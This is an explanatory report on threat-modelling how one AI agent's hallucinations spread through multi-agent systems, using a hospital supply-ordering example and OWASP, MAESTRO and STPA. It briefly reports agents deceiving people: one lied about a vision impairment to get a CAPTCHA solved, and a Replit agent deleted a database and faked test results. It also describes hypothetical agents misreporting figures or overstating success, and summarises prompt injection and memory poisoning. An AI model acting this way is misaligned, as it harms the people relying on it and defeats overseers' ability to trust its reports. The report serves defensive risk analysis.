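# Threat-modelling whether one AI agent's hallucinations can mislead other agents

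## What are hallucinations, multi-agent systems and threat models?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word of a passage, which lets it write fluent prose, computer code or instructions for other software. Some of what it writes is false. In a conversation with a person, a false answer reaches one reader, who may or may not notice. Organisations now also connect language models to one another, so that one model works from text another has written. A false statement can then pass into a plan, an approval and finally a payment before any person sees it. Threat modelling, a practice from computer security, is a systematic way to work out how that might happen and what to do about it.

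### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the evidence the model had. Fluency makes a hallucination look like the rest of the text and so harder to notice than garbled output, which is why *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, includes apparent credibility in its definition.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into factuality errors and faithfulness errors. A factuality error contradicts real-world facts or the reference answer for the task. A faithfulness error contradicts, or is not supported by, the documents, messages or instructions that the model received. Earlier researchers had classified hallucinations mainly by their relation to a source text, which suited tasks such as summarising but worked less well once people began asking models about any subject,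 often without a source text.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A model that has no document to consult and gives the year as 2015 makes a factuality error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the other kind of error, in which a model receives an article reporting the approval but writes in its summary that the agency rejected the vaccine.

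That summary is wrong about both the world and the article, so the two kinds overlap. But an output can also be one kind without being the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. Whether this counts as a hallucination depends on whether the judge checks the answer against the world or the passage. The paper proposes treating every hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of some world that is visible in the output, and stating in advance which world is relevant. Researchers have not settled on one scheme (*HAD* alone has 11 fine-grained categories), but the division into factuality and faithfulness has lasted, and a recent survey, *Reliable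 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still uses it.

The division becomes more useful when models read each other's work. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts both definitions to that setting and includes messages from other models in the evidence used to judge faithfulness. A model that accurately repeats another model's false claim therefore makes a factuality error but not a faithfulness error. A check that only compares each output with its input will miss the false claim.

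None of these definitions involves an intention to mislead. Deliberate deception, by a model or by a person who plants false text for a model to read, can produce the same false sentence, but the evidence about deception and the safeguards against it are different.

### Agents and the ways to connect them

An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code or purchasing systems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes an agent as a model plus scaffolding. The scaffolding is ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions, feeds back the results, gives the model access to outside tools and keeps notes between steps. Many agents run in a loop in which the model writes a plan, the software carries out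 the next action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes again. The report calls a system a workflow, not an agent, if a programmer has fixed the order of the steps beforehand, though errors can cascade through workflows too.

When they write that an agent plans or reasons, they mean that it produces text that would pass for planning or reasoning if a person had written it. The words "trust" and "belief" need to be read the same way when applied to agents.

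A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose outputs become inputs for one another. When a company hires someone, for instance, an HR agent may need an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up payroll. The connection itself is simple. Software copies the text that one agent wrote into the input of another. What varies is the topology, the pattern of who reads whose output:

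- In a chain, each agent reads the output of the one before it.
- In a star, a hub agent hands out subtasks and collects the results. The agents around it generally do not see the whole task.
- In a mesh, every agent reads every other, or nearly so, as in a group discussion.

Agents can also be linked through shared memory, a store that several agents can write to and read from. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, distinguishes memory that lasts for one session from memory that persists. Persistent shared memory connects agents that never exchange a message and may run weeks apart. Real systems often mix these patterns.

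According to Xie and colleagues, a fundamental design premise of multi-agent systems is that division of labour makes them more reliable. Specialised agents each handle part of the task, the system combines their intermediate results, and every handover gives another agent the chance to notice a mistake. Reid and colleagues point out that voting can help too, for the same reason that machine-learning engineers combine the predictions of several models. Suppose three agents each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases and exactly two are wrong in 2.7%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

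The benefit of voting depends on the agents making errors independently. If the three agents always fail on the same questions, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and two of the agents add cost without improving accuracy. Correlated errors, mistakes that several agents tend to make together, are quite likely when all the agents run on the same model or on similar ones. A chain adds a further difficulty because the second agent starts from what the first one wrote. Reid and colleagues conclude that a builder cannot establish the safety of a system by testing its agents one at a time.

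### A hospital that orders supplies

Suppose a hospital uses five AI agents to buy medical supplies. The researcher searches suppliers' websites and documents. The summariser condenses the researcher's notes to a page, and the planner uses that page to work out how much to order and when. The reviewer checks the plan, and the buyer places the order through the hospital's purchasing system. Each agent passes its work to the next, and all five can read and write to a shared memory that persists between orders.

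The researcher needs the delivery time for an item, but none of the pages it has retrieved gives one. It writes "5 days", when the true time is 25. This is a factuality error, and also a faithfulness error because nothing in the researcher's documents supports the figure. The summariser copies the figure into its page, so its summary is correct relative to its input. The planner times the order so that new stock will arrive just as the old stock runs out. The reviewer finds that the plan agrees with the summary, and the buyer places the order. The supplies arrive 20 days after the hospital needed them. The wrong figure is still in the shared memory, where it could affect the next order.

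The summariser might instead flag that the figure has no source, or the reviewer might look up the delivery time itself. To distinguish these outcomes, analysts need to know which agents have adopted the false claim, meaning that they treat it as true by asserting it or relying on it (Xie and colleagues give a formal definition). The planner adopts the 5 even if its plan never mentions a delivery time, because the order date depends on that figure. A reviewer that repeats the 5 in order to reject it has not adopted it. If most of the agents adopt the figure and keep it, the system has reached a false consensus. Analysts call it amplification when a false claim or an error score grows as work passes between agents, and attenuation when it shrinks.

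The reviewer in this story had little information for judging the figure. A record of the figure's provenance (where it came from and whether anyone had checked it) would have shown that no source was listed. The hospital could also have put a trust boundary in front of the buyer, meaning a point where the system must check incoming information before relying on it.

### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system, such as diagrams, to identify concerns about security and privacy. It reduces the work to four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2024), one of the fifteen, traces their wording to revisions between 2006 and 2014. He has firm views on why each question is worded as it is.

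*What are we working on?* Teams often answer with a diagram of how data flows through the system, though Shostack accepts any sketch that gives everyone the same understanding of it. He prefers "working on" to "building" because people who hear "building" are tempted to analyse everything that already exists, when the part still under construction is the easiest to change. In the hospital, the team is working on a chain of five agents that share a memory and can spend money.

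The question *What can go wrong?* is deliberately plain so that a team doesn't have to argue about what counts as a threat. It doesn't require an attacker, although OWASP describes threat modelling as analysis from an adversary's point of view and most of the practice developed around attackers. The manifesto lists focusing too much on adversaries among the habits that spoil the work, and Shostack remarks that people can apply the four questions to crossing a busy street. In the hospital, the researcher may invent a delivery time of 5 days, the other agents may rely on it, and the supplies may arrive 20 days late.

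Deciding how much of the system to examine is harder. Shostack wants each team to concentrate on its own part, and he warns that a wider view yields a smaller share of findings that a team can act on. That is sensible for most software, but separate teams for each hospital agent could easily miss this fault, because the summariser summarised accurately and the planner's arithmetic was right. The threat model has to cover at least the chain from the researcher to the buyer.

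*What are we going to do about it?* As in risk management generally, a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack avoids the word "fix" because fixing is only one of these options, and a team can reasonably leave a risk alone if it records why. In the hospital, the buyer will have to confirm every delivery time with the supplier before it orders.

*Did we do a good enough job?* Shostack's own version is "Did we do a good job?" His colleagues on the manifesto added "enough" with beginners in mind. He sees the benefit but thinks the word draws attention away from the long run, partly because it is hard to tell what is good enough. In the hospital, testers will plant false delivery times in the researcher's notes and count how many end up in an order. A seeded error is a known false claim that testers plant in this way.

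### From failure mode to risk

The second question produces a list of failure modes. Reid and colleagues use that term for a specific mechanism through which a system can fail, and they use "risk" for a failure mode together with its probability and the severity of its consequences. For example, "an invented delivery time passes from the researcher to the buyer without a check" is a failure mode. It is the same failure mode whether the item is printer paper or a drug that patients need every day, but the risk is much greater for the drug.

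Risk managers in many industries take their vocabulary from ISO 31000, a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. The document offers only guidance, so no company can be certified as complying with it. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023, and a ballot on a draft revision opened in January 2026.

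ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Its companion vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full, defines each step. Risk identification means finding, recognising and describing risks, including their sources, causes and possible consequences. Risk analysis means understanding the nature of a risk and determining its level, which combines the consequences with their likelihood. Likelihood may be a number or a verbal judgement. Risk evaluation compares the result of the analysis with the organisation's criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable.

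For the hospital, identification is complete once someone has written down how the invented figure could travel from the researcher to an order. Analysis means estimating how often that would happen and what a 20-day shortage would do. Evaluation means deciding whether the hospital can accept that risk. A hospital with two months of stock might reasonably accept a risk that another hospital would reject on the same estimates.

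The word "evaluation" often causes confusion. AI developers use it for a technical test of a model, such as a set of exam questions, but in ISO's terms such a test is material for analysis. A team can report that its agents passed every evaluation even if nobody has decided whether the risk is acceptable. Reid and colleagues deliberately do not make that decision, because it depends on what each organisation uses the system for and how much risk it is willing to bear.

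## Is a spreading hallucination an attack or an accident?

The hospital's order was late because one agent invented a delivery time and the others relied on it, which needed no attacker. OWASP's guide to agent threats nevertheless lists this problem under the heading "Cascading Hallucination Attacks". Engineers trained on aircraft or medical devices would probably call the same event a failure and not look for a culprit. The label affects which causes a team considers, how it estimates likelihood and which controls it chooses.

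### OWASP's Cascading Hallucination Attacks

Of the threats numbered T1 to T17 in OWASP's guide, T5, "cascading hallucinations", is the closest match to the hospital's problem. OWASP had already listed misinformation as a risk of ordinary language-model applications, and it introduced the new term for what agents add to that risk. A single agent can reinforce its own false statement by storing it in memory or reviewing its own work, and several agents can amplify one through the messages they exchange.

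OWASP's introduction to the idea has no attacker in it. In its example, one agent misreads an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and later agents validate that judgement and act on it. The formal definition is different. There, T5 attacks "exploit an AI's tendency to generate contextually plausible but false information", and all four scenarios in the entry have an attacker:

- An attacker slips false product details into a sales agent's responses, and the details accumulate in its memory and logs.
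- An attacker puts the addresses of non-existent software services into an agent's context, and the agent leaks data by trying to call them.
- An attacker implants a false treatment guideline in a medical system, where it compounds with earlier hallucinations.
- An attacker supplies false exchange rates, and agents negotiate currency deals at unrealistic prices.

The currency scenario barely involves hallucination, since a person supplied the falsehood and the agents were faithful to the evidence they had. T5 therefore groups claims that a model invents with claims that a person plants. A reader who skimmed the entry for its scenarios would worry only about planted claims.

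Three other entries in the guide also deal with false information or deceptive behaviour. Each could produce the same wrong figure at the hospital:

| OWASP entry | Where the false statement comes from | A hospital version |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Memory Poisoning | An attacker puts false data into an agent's memory | Someone with access to the shared memory changes a stored delivery time from 25 days to 5 |
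| T5, Cascading Hallucination Attacks | A model produces a plausible falsehood, by itself or with an attacker's help, and agents reinforce it | The researcher finds no delivery time and writes "5 days" |
| T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviours | An agent pursues its goal by harmful or deceptive means | The researcher finds the true figure but reports 5 because orders with short delivery times get approved |
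| T12, Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker manipulates the messages between agents | Someone intercepts the researcher's notes and changes 25 to 5 before the summariser reads them |

The planner works from "5 days" in all four cases, and its plan would not reveal which one had occurred. Earlier records could narrow it down. A log of changes to the shared memory would expose the T1 version, and comparing the message sent with the message received would expose the T12 version. If the researcher's own notes already contained the 5, someone would have to look at the pages it retrieved. A page that gave 25 days would raise suspicion of T7, although the researcher might have misread it.

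OWASP distinguishes T7 from hallucination because the behaviour comes from advanced reasoning, not random error. In one of its examples, an agent got a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The false claim served the agent's goal, which an invented delivery time usually doesn't. OWASP does not apply this distinction consistently. Its summary of T7 describes a threat that arises without direct malicious input, but the longer description starts with attackers who exploit prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). OWASP also acknowledges that misaligned behaviour and cascading hallucinations overlap somewhat.

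The way agents are rewarded helps explain the overlap. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck from a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, summarizes an OpenAI paper as finding that an emphasis on supplying answers amplifies hallucinations. If the hospital's developers had rewarded the researcher for filling in every field, the invented figure would partly be a result of that reward. That still seems a poor reason to call it deception without evidence that the agent had the right figure and withheld it.

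Unclear categories also distort the record of past incidents. OWASP's guide describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP files this under Supply Chain Attacks, next to a case in which an attacker inserted a destructive instruction into Amazon's coding agent. Sotiropoulos files the Replit incident under Rogue Agents. Neither account of the Replit incident mentions an attacker, and the causes that OWASP lists, such as too little separation between testing and live systems, are engineering faults. Anyone counting incidents filed under "hallucination" to learn how often hallucinations do harm would miss this one.

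### Cascading failures, whatever started them

OWASP (2025) also published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025, a list of the most critical security risks that it developed with more than 100 experts. The eighth entry, ASI08, is Cascading Failures. Sotiropoulos summarises it as "a single fault or malicious event" that propagates across interlinked agents. According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP describes it as an initial defect being amplified into system-wide impact, with symptoms such as rapid propagation and spread from one customer's systems to another's. The security company Adversa AI calls propagation the defining characteristic in its guide to the entry.

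An analyst can therefore record the hospital's late order under ASI08 (cascading failures) without deciding who or what was to blame. Poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents have their own entries, ASI06 and ASI07, so an analyst can list a planted figure under one of these for how it got in and under ASI08 for how it spread. An invented figure goes only under ASI08, because none of the ten entries covers the invention itself. OWASP's draft severity-scoring system also lists cascading failures separately from memory manipulation.

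In *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, an early public draft of the entry, Henderson and Nagpal list hallucination first among the possible causes. They imagine a planner that hallucinates "Finance approved mass refunds" and an executor that then processes thousands of refunds without checking. They also give a good reason for considering the spread as well as the source. Agents may have saved partial plans based on bad data, and those plans can keep causing failures after someone has corrected the data.

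Yet all five of their worked scenarios begin with an attack. In the hospital network scenario, a malicious update corrupts a drug-interaction database, and the pharmacy agent passes false compatibility data to a treatment-planning agent. Other hospitals' agents then adopt the resulting protocols without human review. If the pharmacy agent had hallucinated the compatibility data instead, every later step could stay the same.

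Sotiropoulos's slide on ASI08 has a similar mismatch. In its example, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack, either through hallucination or because someone injected a false alert, and other agents shut down systems in response. The explanation above the example covers only attackers who plant forged content. It is almost identical to the explanation on his memory poisoning slide, so it may be a copying error.

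### MAESTRO and a proposed extension

Older threat-modelling methods fit the accidental case poorly. STRIDE, a widely used method from Microsoft, sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The hospital's researcher is the agent it appears to be, and nobody has altered its message, so neither spoofing nor tampering applies. The other four categories don't fit an invented delivery time either. OWASP says such methods need expanding for AI, and describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE to agents.

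Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in February 2025. Analysts using it divide a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider agent ecosystem. They list the threats in each layer, then look for threats that cross between layers.

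At the hospital, the invented figure would appear first in the foundation-model layer and then in the data layer, because the shared memory keeps it. It would also involve the observability layer if the logs record that a message arrived but not whether its figures had a source. Checking each layer helps avoid overlooking part of the system. It is less helpful for tracing the error, because the five agents it passed through all rest on much the same layers. OWASP chose not to follow any one method in its guide, partly because methods can put newcomers off and partly because MAESTRO also covers threats unrelated to agents.

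OWASP has a separate threat-modelling guide for multi-agent systems, which uses MAESTRO's layers. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) proposed 17 more classes of threat for it. They judged that the guide partly covered seven of these and did not cover the other ten. One of the seven is "Hallucinated Inference". They object that the guide treats hallucinations as isolated events rather than as something that propagates. In their example, which has no attacker, an executor agent hallucinates a software function and a verifier accepts it because of prior trust.

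The criticism applies to the multi-agent guide but not to T5, because OWASP's description of T5 includes amplification between agents. The proposal adds a class in which accidental error is the main case. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt do the same for goal drift, in which agents restate a task to one another until its meaning changes, as in the game of telephone.

Two of their other classes are harder to classify as attacks or accidents. In one, an executor overstates its success to a verifier so that its work will not be rolled back. Nobody outside the system has interfered, but the false report serves the agent's own performance measure, so the case is closer to T7 than to hallucination. In the other, a security filter removes some of a query's context while cleaning it up, so a database returns the wrong data. Here a defence against attackers has introduced the false premise, and a team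 that considered only attackers would have no reason to look for it. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe their approach as anticipatory, so a threat's inclusion on the list is little evidence of how often it happens.

### Scoring 16 frameworks

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure how well existing frameworks cover such threats. They wrote an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems and had a generative AI model look for threats in it. They prompted the model to reason adversarially and to explain why each threat differed from known single-model threats. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the resulting candidates, about 1,700 in all, for plausibility and scope. Nguyen and colleagues organised the risks into 193 main items in nine categories and scored 16 frameworks against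 every item on a three-point scale.

Non-determinism had the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks, 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Non-determinism means a system can respond differently to the same input, so it might fail a test tomorrow that it passes today. Nguyen and colleagues set 2 as the minimum average to expect, which suggests the scale runs from 1 to 3 and that 1.231 is close to the bottom.

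Their introduction contains a likely explanation. They argue that most existing frameworks assume software follows a predictable path, keeps no memory between runs, has clear trust boundaries and faces identifiable hostile inputs. People who write a framework on those assumptions have little reason to include controls for a system that varies by itself. There is also no attacker whose techniques they could catalogue. The specificity of the 193 items may contribute too, since a general framework will score badly against them even where its advice would help.

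The headline percentages may be average scores rather than shares of items covered. Nguyen and colleagues report that OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind T5 and ASI08, leads with 65.3% coverage, but that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. If OWASP had covered 65.3% of the items, it would have covered at least that share of one category. The two results would be consistent if the percentage is an average score divided by the maximum. OWASP's average would then be 1.96 out of 3, just under the expected minimum, and a framework that ignored every item would still get 33%.

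Scoring of this kind can show which subjects a document mentions, help a team choose what to read first, and expose subjects that nearly everyone has left out. It can't show that a hospital following the highest-scoring framework would have fewer late orders. The scores also depend on the list of items, which in this case came from adversarial prompts. None of the nine categories is about false statements spreading, although some of the items are. One item with "Tool Argument Injection" in its title includes an example in which nobody injects anything. An agent extracts the wrong user ID from a conversation, and a second agent assumes the ID is valid and looks up the wrong person's accounts.

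### Safety engineering

Safety engineers start from a loss they want to prevent and work back to whatever could cause it. The causes may or may not include an adversary.

Security guidance also covers accidents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, revised in 2012), divides threat sources into adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. Assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. For the other three, which involve no hostile intent, they rate the range of effects. An invented delivery time falls between accidental and structural. NIST's accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work, and its structural sources are equipment and software that fail through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond what they were built for. The researcher agent is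 software, but it was working under normal conditions and made the kind of mistake NIST associates with people. A team could defend either category, and both would include the invented delivery time in the threat model.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which grew out of US military reliability work in the 1940s, analysts go through a system one component at a time and write down how each could fail, what the effect would be and how anyone would notice. Many teams then rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three numbers to decide what to deal with first. For the researcher at the hospital, analysts would write that it may state a delivery time without a source, that the order may then go out late, and that nobody is likely to notice before the stock runs out.

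The reviewer's row is harder to fill in because the reviewer did its check correctly. FMEA suits parts that break, and it usually considers failures one at a time. The late order came from the combination of an unsupported figure and a reviewer that had not been told to look for support.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant for accidents in which every part works as intended. Analysts treat safety as a control problem. They identify the losses and hazards, diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, and list the control actions that would be unsafe. Omitting an action can be unsafe, as can taking it when it is harmful, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. The analysts then work out what could cause each one.

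For the hospital, the loss is that patients go without treatment, and the hazard is that the stock runs out. One unsafe control action is that the buyer orders too late. This could happen because the planner assumes delivery takes 5 days and gets no feedback to correct this until the stock has run out. Analysts can find the missing feedback this way without deciding which agent was at fault.

STPA does not produce a probability, so a team would need another method to compare this risk with others. The analysts also have to draw the control structure in advance, and that diagram could soon be out of date. Henderson and Nagpal point out that agents can connect to new tools or other agents while a system is running, along links its designers never mapped.

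Some AI researchers already treat the problem as one of reliability. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes MAS-FIRE, a method for testing how a multi-agent system copes with injected faults. Its 15 fault types include hallucination within an agent and blind trust between agents. The hospital had both faults and could work on either. The organisers of *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, treat error cascades as failures for researchers to define and reproduce. The Gradient Institute (2025) report lists "Cascading Reliability Failures" as a failure mode.

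### What each view would miss at the hospital

The best argument for treating the problem as an attack is that attackers adapt. Suppose a dishonest supplier notices that the hospital's researcher agent invents a short delivery time whenever a web page doesn't give one. The supplier could remove the delivery times from its pages. A filter would find no false text there, because the agent would invent the falsehood itself. A test on last year's orders might show that invented delivery times affect one order in 200, but that rate would be a poor guide to the risk, because the supplier could make them happen on almost every order for one drug.

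*The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, builds this kind of opponent into its framework. It follows an attack through four phases: the text an agent reads, its reasoning, its dealings with other agents, and irreversible harm. In the first phase, the attacker tries to maximise the chance that a chosen piece of text enters the model's context window, the limited input it works from, and influences what it writes undetected. This is a sensible model of an intelligent opponent, but a team using it would have nothing to enter for the first phase when the researcher invented the 5 by itself.

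Authentication also misses errors that the sending agent makes itself. OWASP recommends cryptographic authentication of messages against T12, and this would stop an outsider from changing 25 to 5 on the way to the summariser. But if the researcher itself wrote the wrong figure, "5 days", authentication would confirm only that the message came from the researcher and that nobody had altered it. A careless designer might even treat the successful check as evidence that the figure is right.

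Piccardo and colleagues point out that Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, verifies who is making a request but not why. They want systems to also check the request's purpose and whether it fits the agent's role. The hospital's researcher would pass those checks, because its job is to report delivery times to the summariser. To catch a wrong figure, somebody has to compare it with the supplier's own records.

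The argument for the safety view is that the accident can happen on any day, even to a hospital that nobody has a reason to attack. A team can examine the step from the summariser to the planner without first imagining a motive. STPA in particular would lead it to a fault that no single agent committed. Without an adversary in mind, though, the same team might add a second researcher agent and assume that the two would seldom make the same mistake. A supplier that controls a web page both agents read can mislead both at once. Safety engineers can include such causes in their analyses, and William Young and Leveson adapted STPA for security as STPA-Sec, but somebody has to think of them.

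A hospital can consider both attack and accident in the same analysis. Its team could draw the chain from the researcher to the buyer once, then list several ways a false delivery time could enter it: the researcher invents it, an outsider plants it, or the researcher misreports a figure it found. The likelihood of each needs separate evidence. Much of the work on the later steps can serve all three, since the planner does the same arithmetic wherever the false figure came from.

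Whether a false claim was planted or hallucinated can still affect how far it spreads. An attacker who knows that the reviewer questions any delivery time under a week can plant a figure of 12 days instead of 5, perhaps with a forged link to a supplier's page. The researcher agent doesn't usually tailor its hallucinations to the reviewer. If the hospital's testers find that the reviewer catches nine in ten hallucinated figures, they can't assume it would catch the same share of planted ones.

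## By what routes does a false claim reach another agent?

A false delivery time can mislead the planner only by reaching it, whether the time was invented or planted. To find the possible routes, analysts map the system, drawing a box for each agent, data store and outside service, and an arrow wherever text can pass from one box to another. For each arrow, they note who can write the text, who reads it, what information accompanies it and how long it stays.

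On such a map, the hospital's chain has only four message arrows, from the researcher to the summariser and so on to the buyer. The shared memory adds 20 routes, because each of the five agents can read what any of the other four stored. Some stores are easy to leave off the map. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) count tool logs, cached summaries and saved planning states among the places inside a system that can reinforce an error.

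### The delivery time, step by step

The invented figure reaches the first order through the summary and a later order through the shared memory. Something disappears at every step.

| Step | At the hospital | What disappears | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | The researcher finds no delivery time and produces "5 days" | The fact that no page gave a figure | Allowing "not found" as an answer |
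| Written into a message | The researcher sends the figure to the summariser | Any doubt the model had | A source field that software checks |
| Summarised | The summariser copies the 5 onto its page | The list of pages searched, and any caveats | Checking the summary against the suppliers' pages as well as the notes |
| Stored | The memory gains the entry "supplier delivers in 5 days" | The author, the date and the order it concerned | Keeping unsourced claims out of memory |
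| Retrieved | A month later, the planner looks up the supplier for another order | The entry's age, unless the software displays it | An expiry date on each entry |
| Relied on | The planner counts back 5 days from the day the stock runs out | The figure itself, since the plan contains only an order date | Listing the assumptions behind each date |
| Acted on | The buyer places the order | The chance to change course cheaply | Confirming the delivery time with the supplier first |

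A language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, but the next agent receives only the one that the software selected, and the text doesn't show how uncertain the model was. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with search queries in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, and the following example applies their numbers to delivery times. Suppose one model gives "5 days" a probability of 0.95 and two other figures 0.03 and 0.02. A second model gives the same three figures 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If the software picks the most likely figure, both models send "5 days".

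The loss can be measured with entropy, a standard measure of how widely probability is spread. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. The first model's entropy is about 0.33 bits and the second's is about 1.58, almost the maximum for three options. The message contains a single figure in both cases, so its entropy is zero. The next agent may then over-trust a near-guess because it arrived with no sign of uncertainty, which Shi and colleagues call "confidence laundering".

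They also ran a small experiment in which Qwen-1.5B, a deliberately small model, answered each question 20 times using web search. They counted a question as uncertain if its answers varied widely in meaning. A second component then had to identify the uncertain questions. It did better with a signal taken from the model's internal activations than with the answer alone, a confidence score or a written description of the uncertainty. Many companies can't access the internals of the models they use, so they may not be able to use this remedy. It also only helps when the model is uncertain. A researcher agent that assigned 0.95 confidence to an invented figure would pass on very little uncertainty, though the missing source would still reveal the problem.

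### Direct messages

Agents often send each other free text, and the receiver may fill in whatever the sender left out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a message that contains nothing false but omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent wrongly assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

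A form would have shown that the departure airport was missing, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask. Reid and colleagues rate structured handoffs of this kind among the most effective protections against cascading errors. But a form can also encourage the error it is meant to prevent. Shi and colleagues warn that a value in a structured field looks validated, and a delivery-time field that accepts only numbers encourages a researcher who hasn't found one to make it up. The hospital's form needs to accept "not found" and include a field for the page the figure came from.

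### Summaries

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working system, built on Claude 4 models, in which agents condense information for one another. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then starts subagents, typically three to five, which search separately and return their findings. The lead agent combines these findings and decides whether to search further. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent reads the documents and the report to determine where the citations belong.

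The lead agent has already decided what to search for next, and when to stop, before the citation agent begins, so later searches could already depend on a figure that a subagent invented. The citation agent might find that no document supports the figure, or it might attach a page that happens to contain the same number.

Summaries tend to lose the details that would expose a guess. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) found that language models condensing company filings for investment decisions often kept the headline results but dropped the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. When a summary of a quarterly report had led to a different decision from the full text, restoring the missing context brought back the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding boilerplate or random facts from the same filing did so in 16–19%, so missing context was probably part of the cause,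 though far from all of it. At the hospital, a summariser could easily drop the caveat "the supplier's page gives no delivery time" and keep the 5.

Agents also summarise their own work when their context window is nearly full, a step called compaction. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction used in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which is to write a handoff summary "for another LLM that will resume the task". The summary must cover progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and critical data, but it doesn't have to say which statements the model has checked. A note then tells the next model to "build on the work that has already been done and avoid duplicating work". This saves time, but it discourages the next model from repeating the search, which is how it would discover that nobody ever found a delivery time.

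Compaction can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) sorts 29 failed runs by the error in the summary. In 15, the summary changed the meaning of the task. One user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for, but the summary mentioned only "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the note. Other summaries included a made-up deliverable, contradicted what the agent had observed or presented partial results as complete.

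Rewriting may do more of this damage than shortening. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), reviewing other researchers' tests, reports that compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. In a separate test on coding tasks, replacing old observations with placeholders worked as well as summarising them and cost less.

### Shared memory

A claim can change on its way into shared memory. Liu and Zhao point out in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) that a memory can combine true facts into a false one, shift the date of an event or record a plan as something that happened. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, of the job and that the job was the reason for the move.

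Liu and Zhao asked three models to decide which of 391 proposed memories to admit. According to labels from other model assessments, 78 of these were unsupported by the evidence, yet the models admitted between 59% and 89% of those 78. Showing the models more of the earlier conversation helped them keep valid memories with incomplete citations, but two of the three became worse at rejecting unsupported ones.

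*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems for chat assistants on a problem close to the hospital's. It measured how often each system ignored statements that the assistant had made and the user had never confirmed. In the longer of two tests, MemOS captured 82% of the facts it should have stored but ignored only 29% of the unconfirmed statements. Mem0-Graph ignored 88% of those statements but captured just 2% of the facts. A good score for keeping out false memories therefore means little by itself, because a system that stores almost nothing will get one.

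Memory can also drop the conditions attached to a claim. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests of consolidation, the merging and rewriting of stored entries. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, consolidation kept a claim but lost the limits its source had placed on using it. For example, the researcher might store "about 5 days, for rough planning only", and the buyer might later find only "5 days".

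### Files and code

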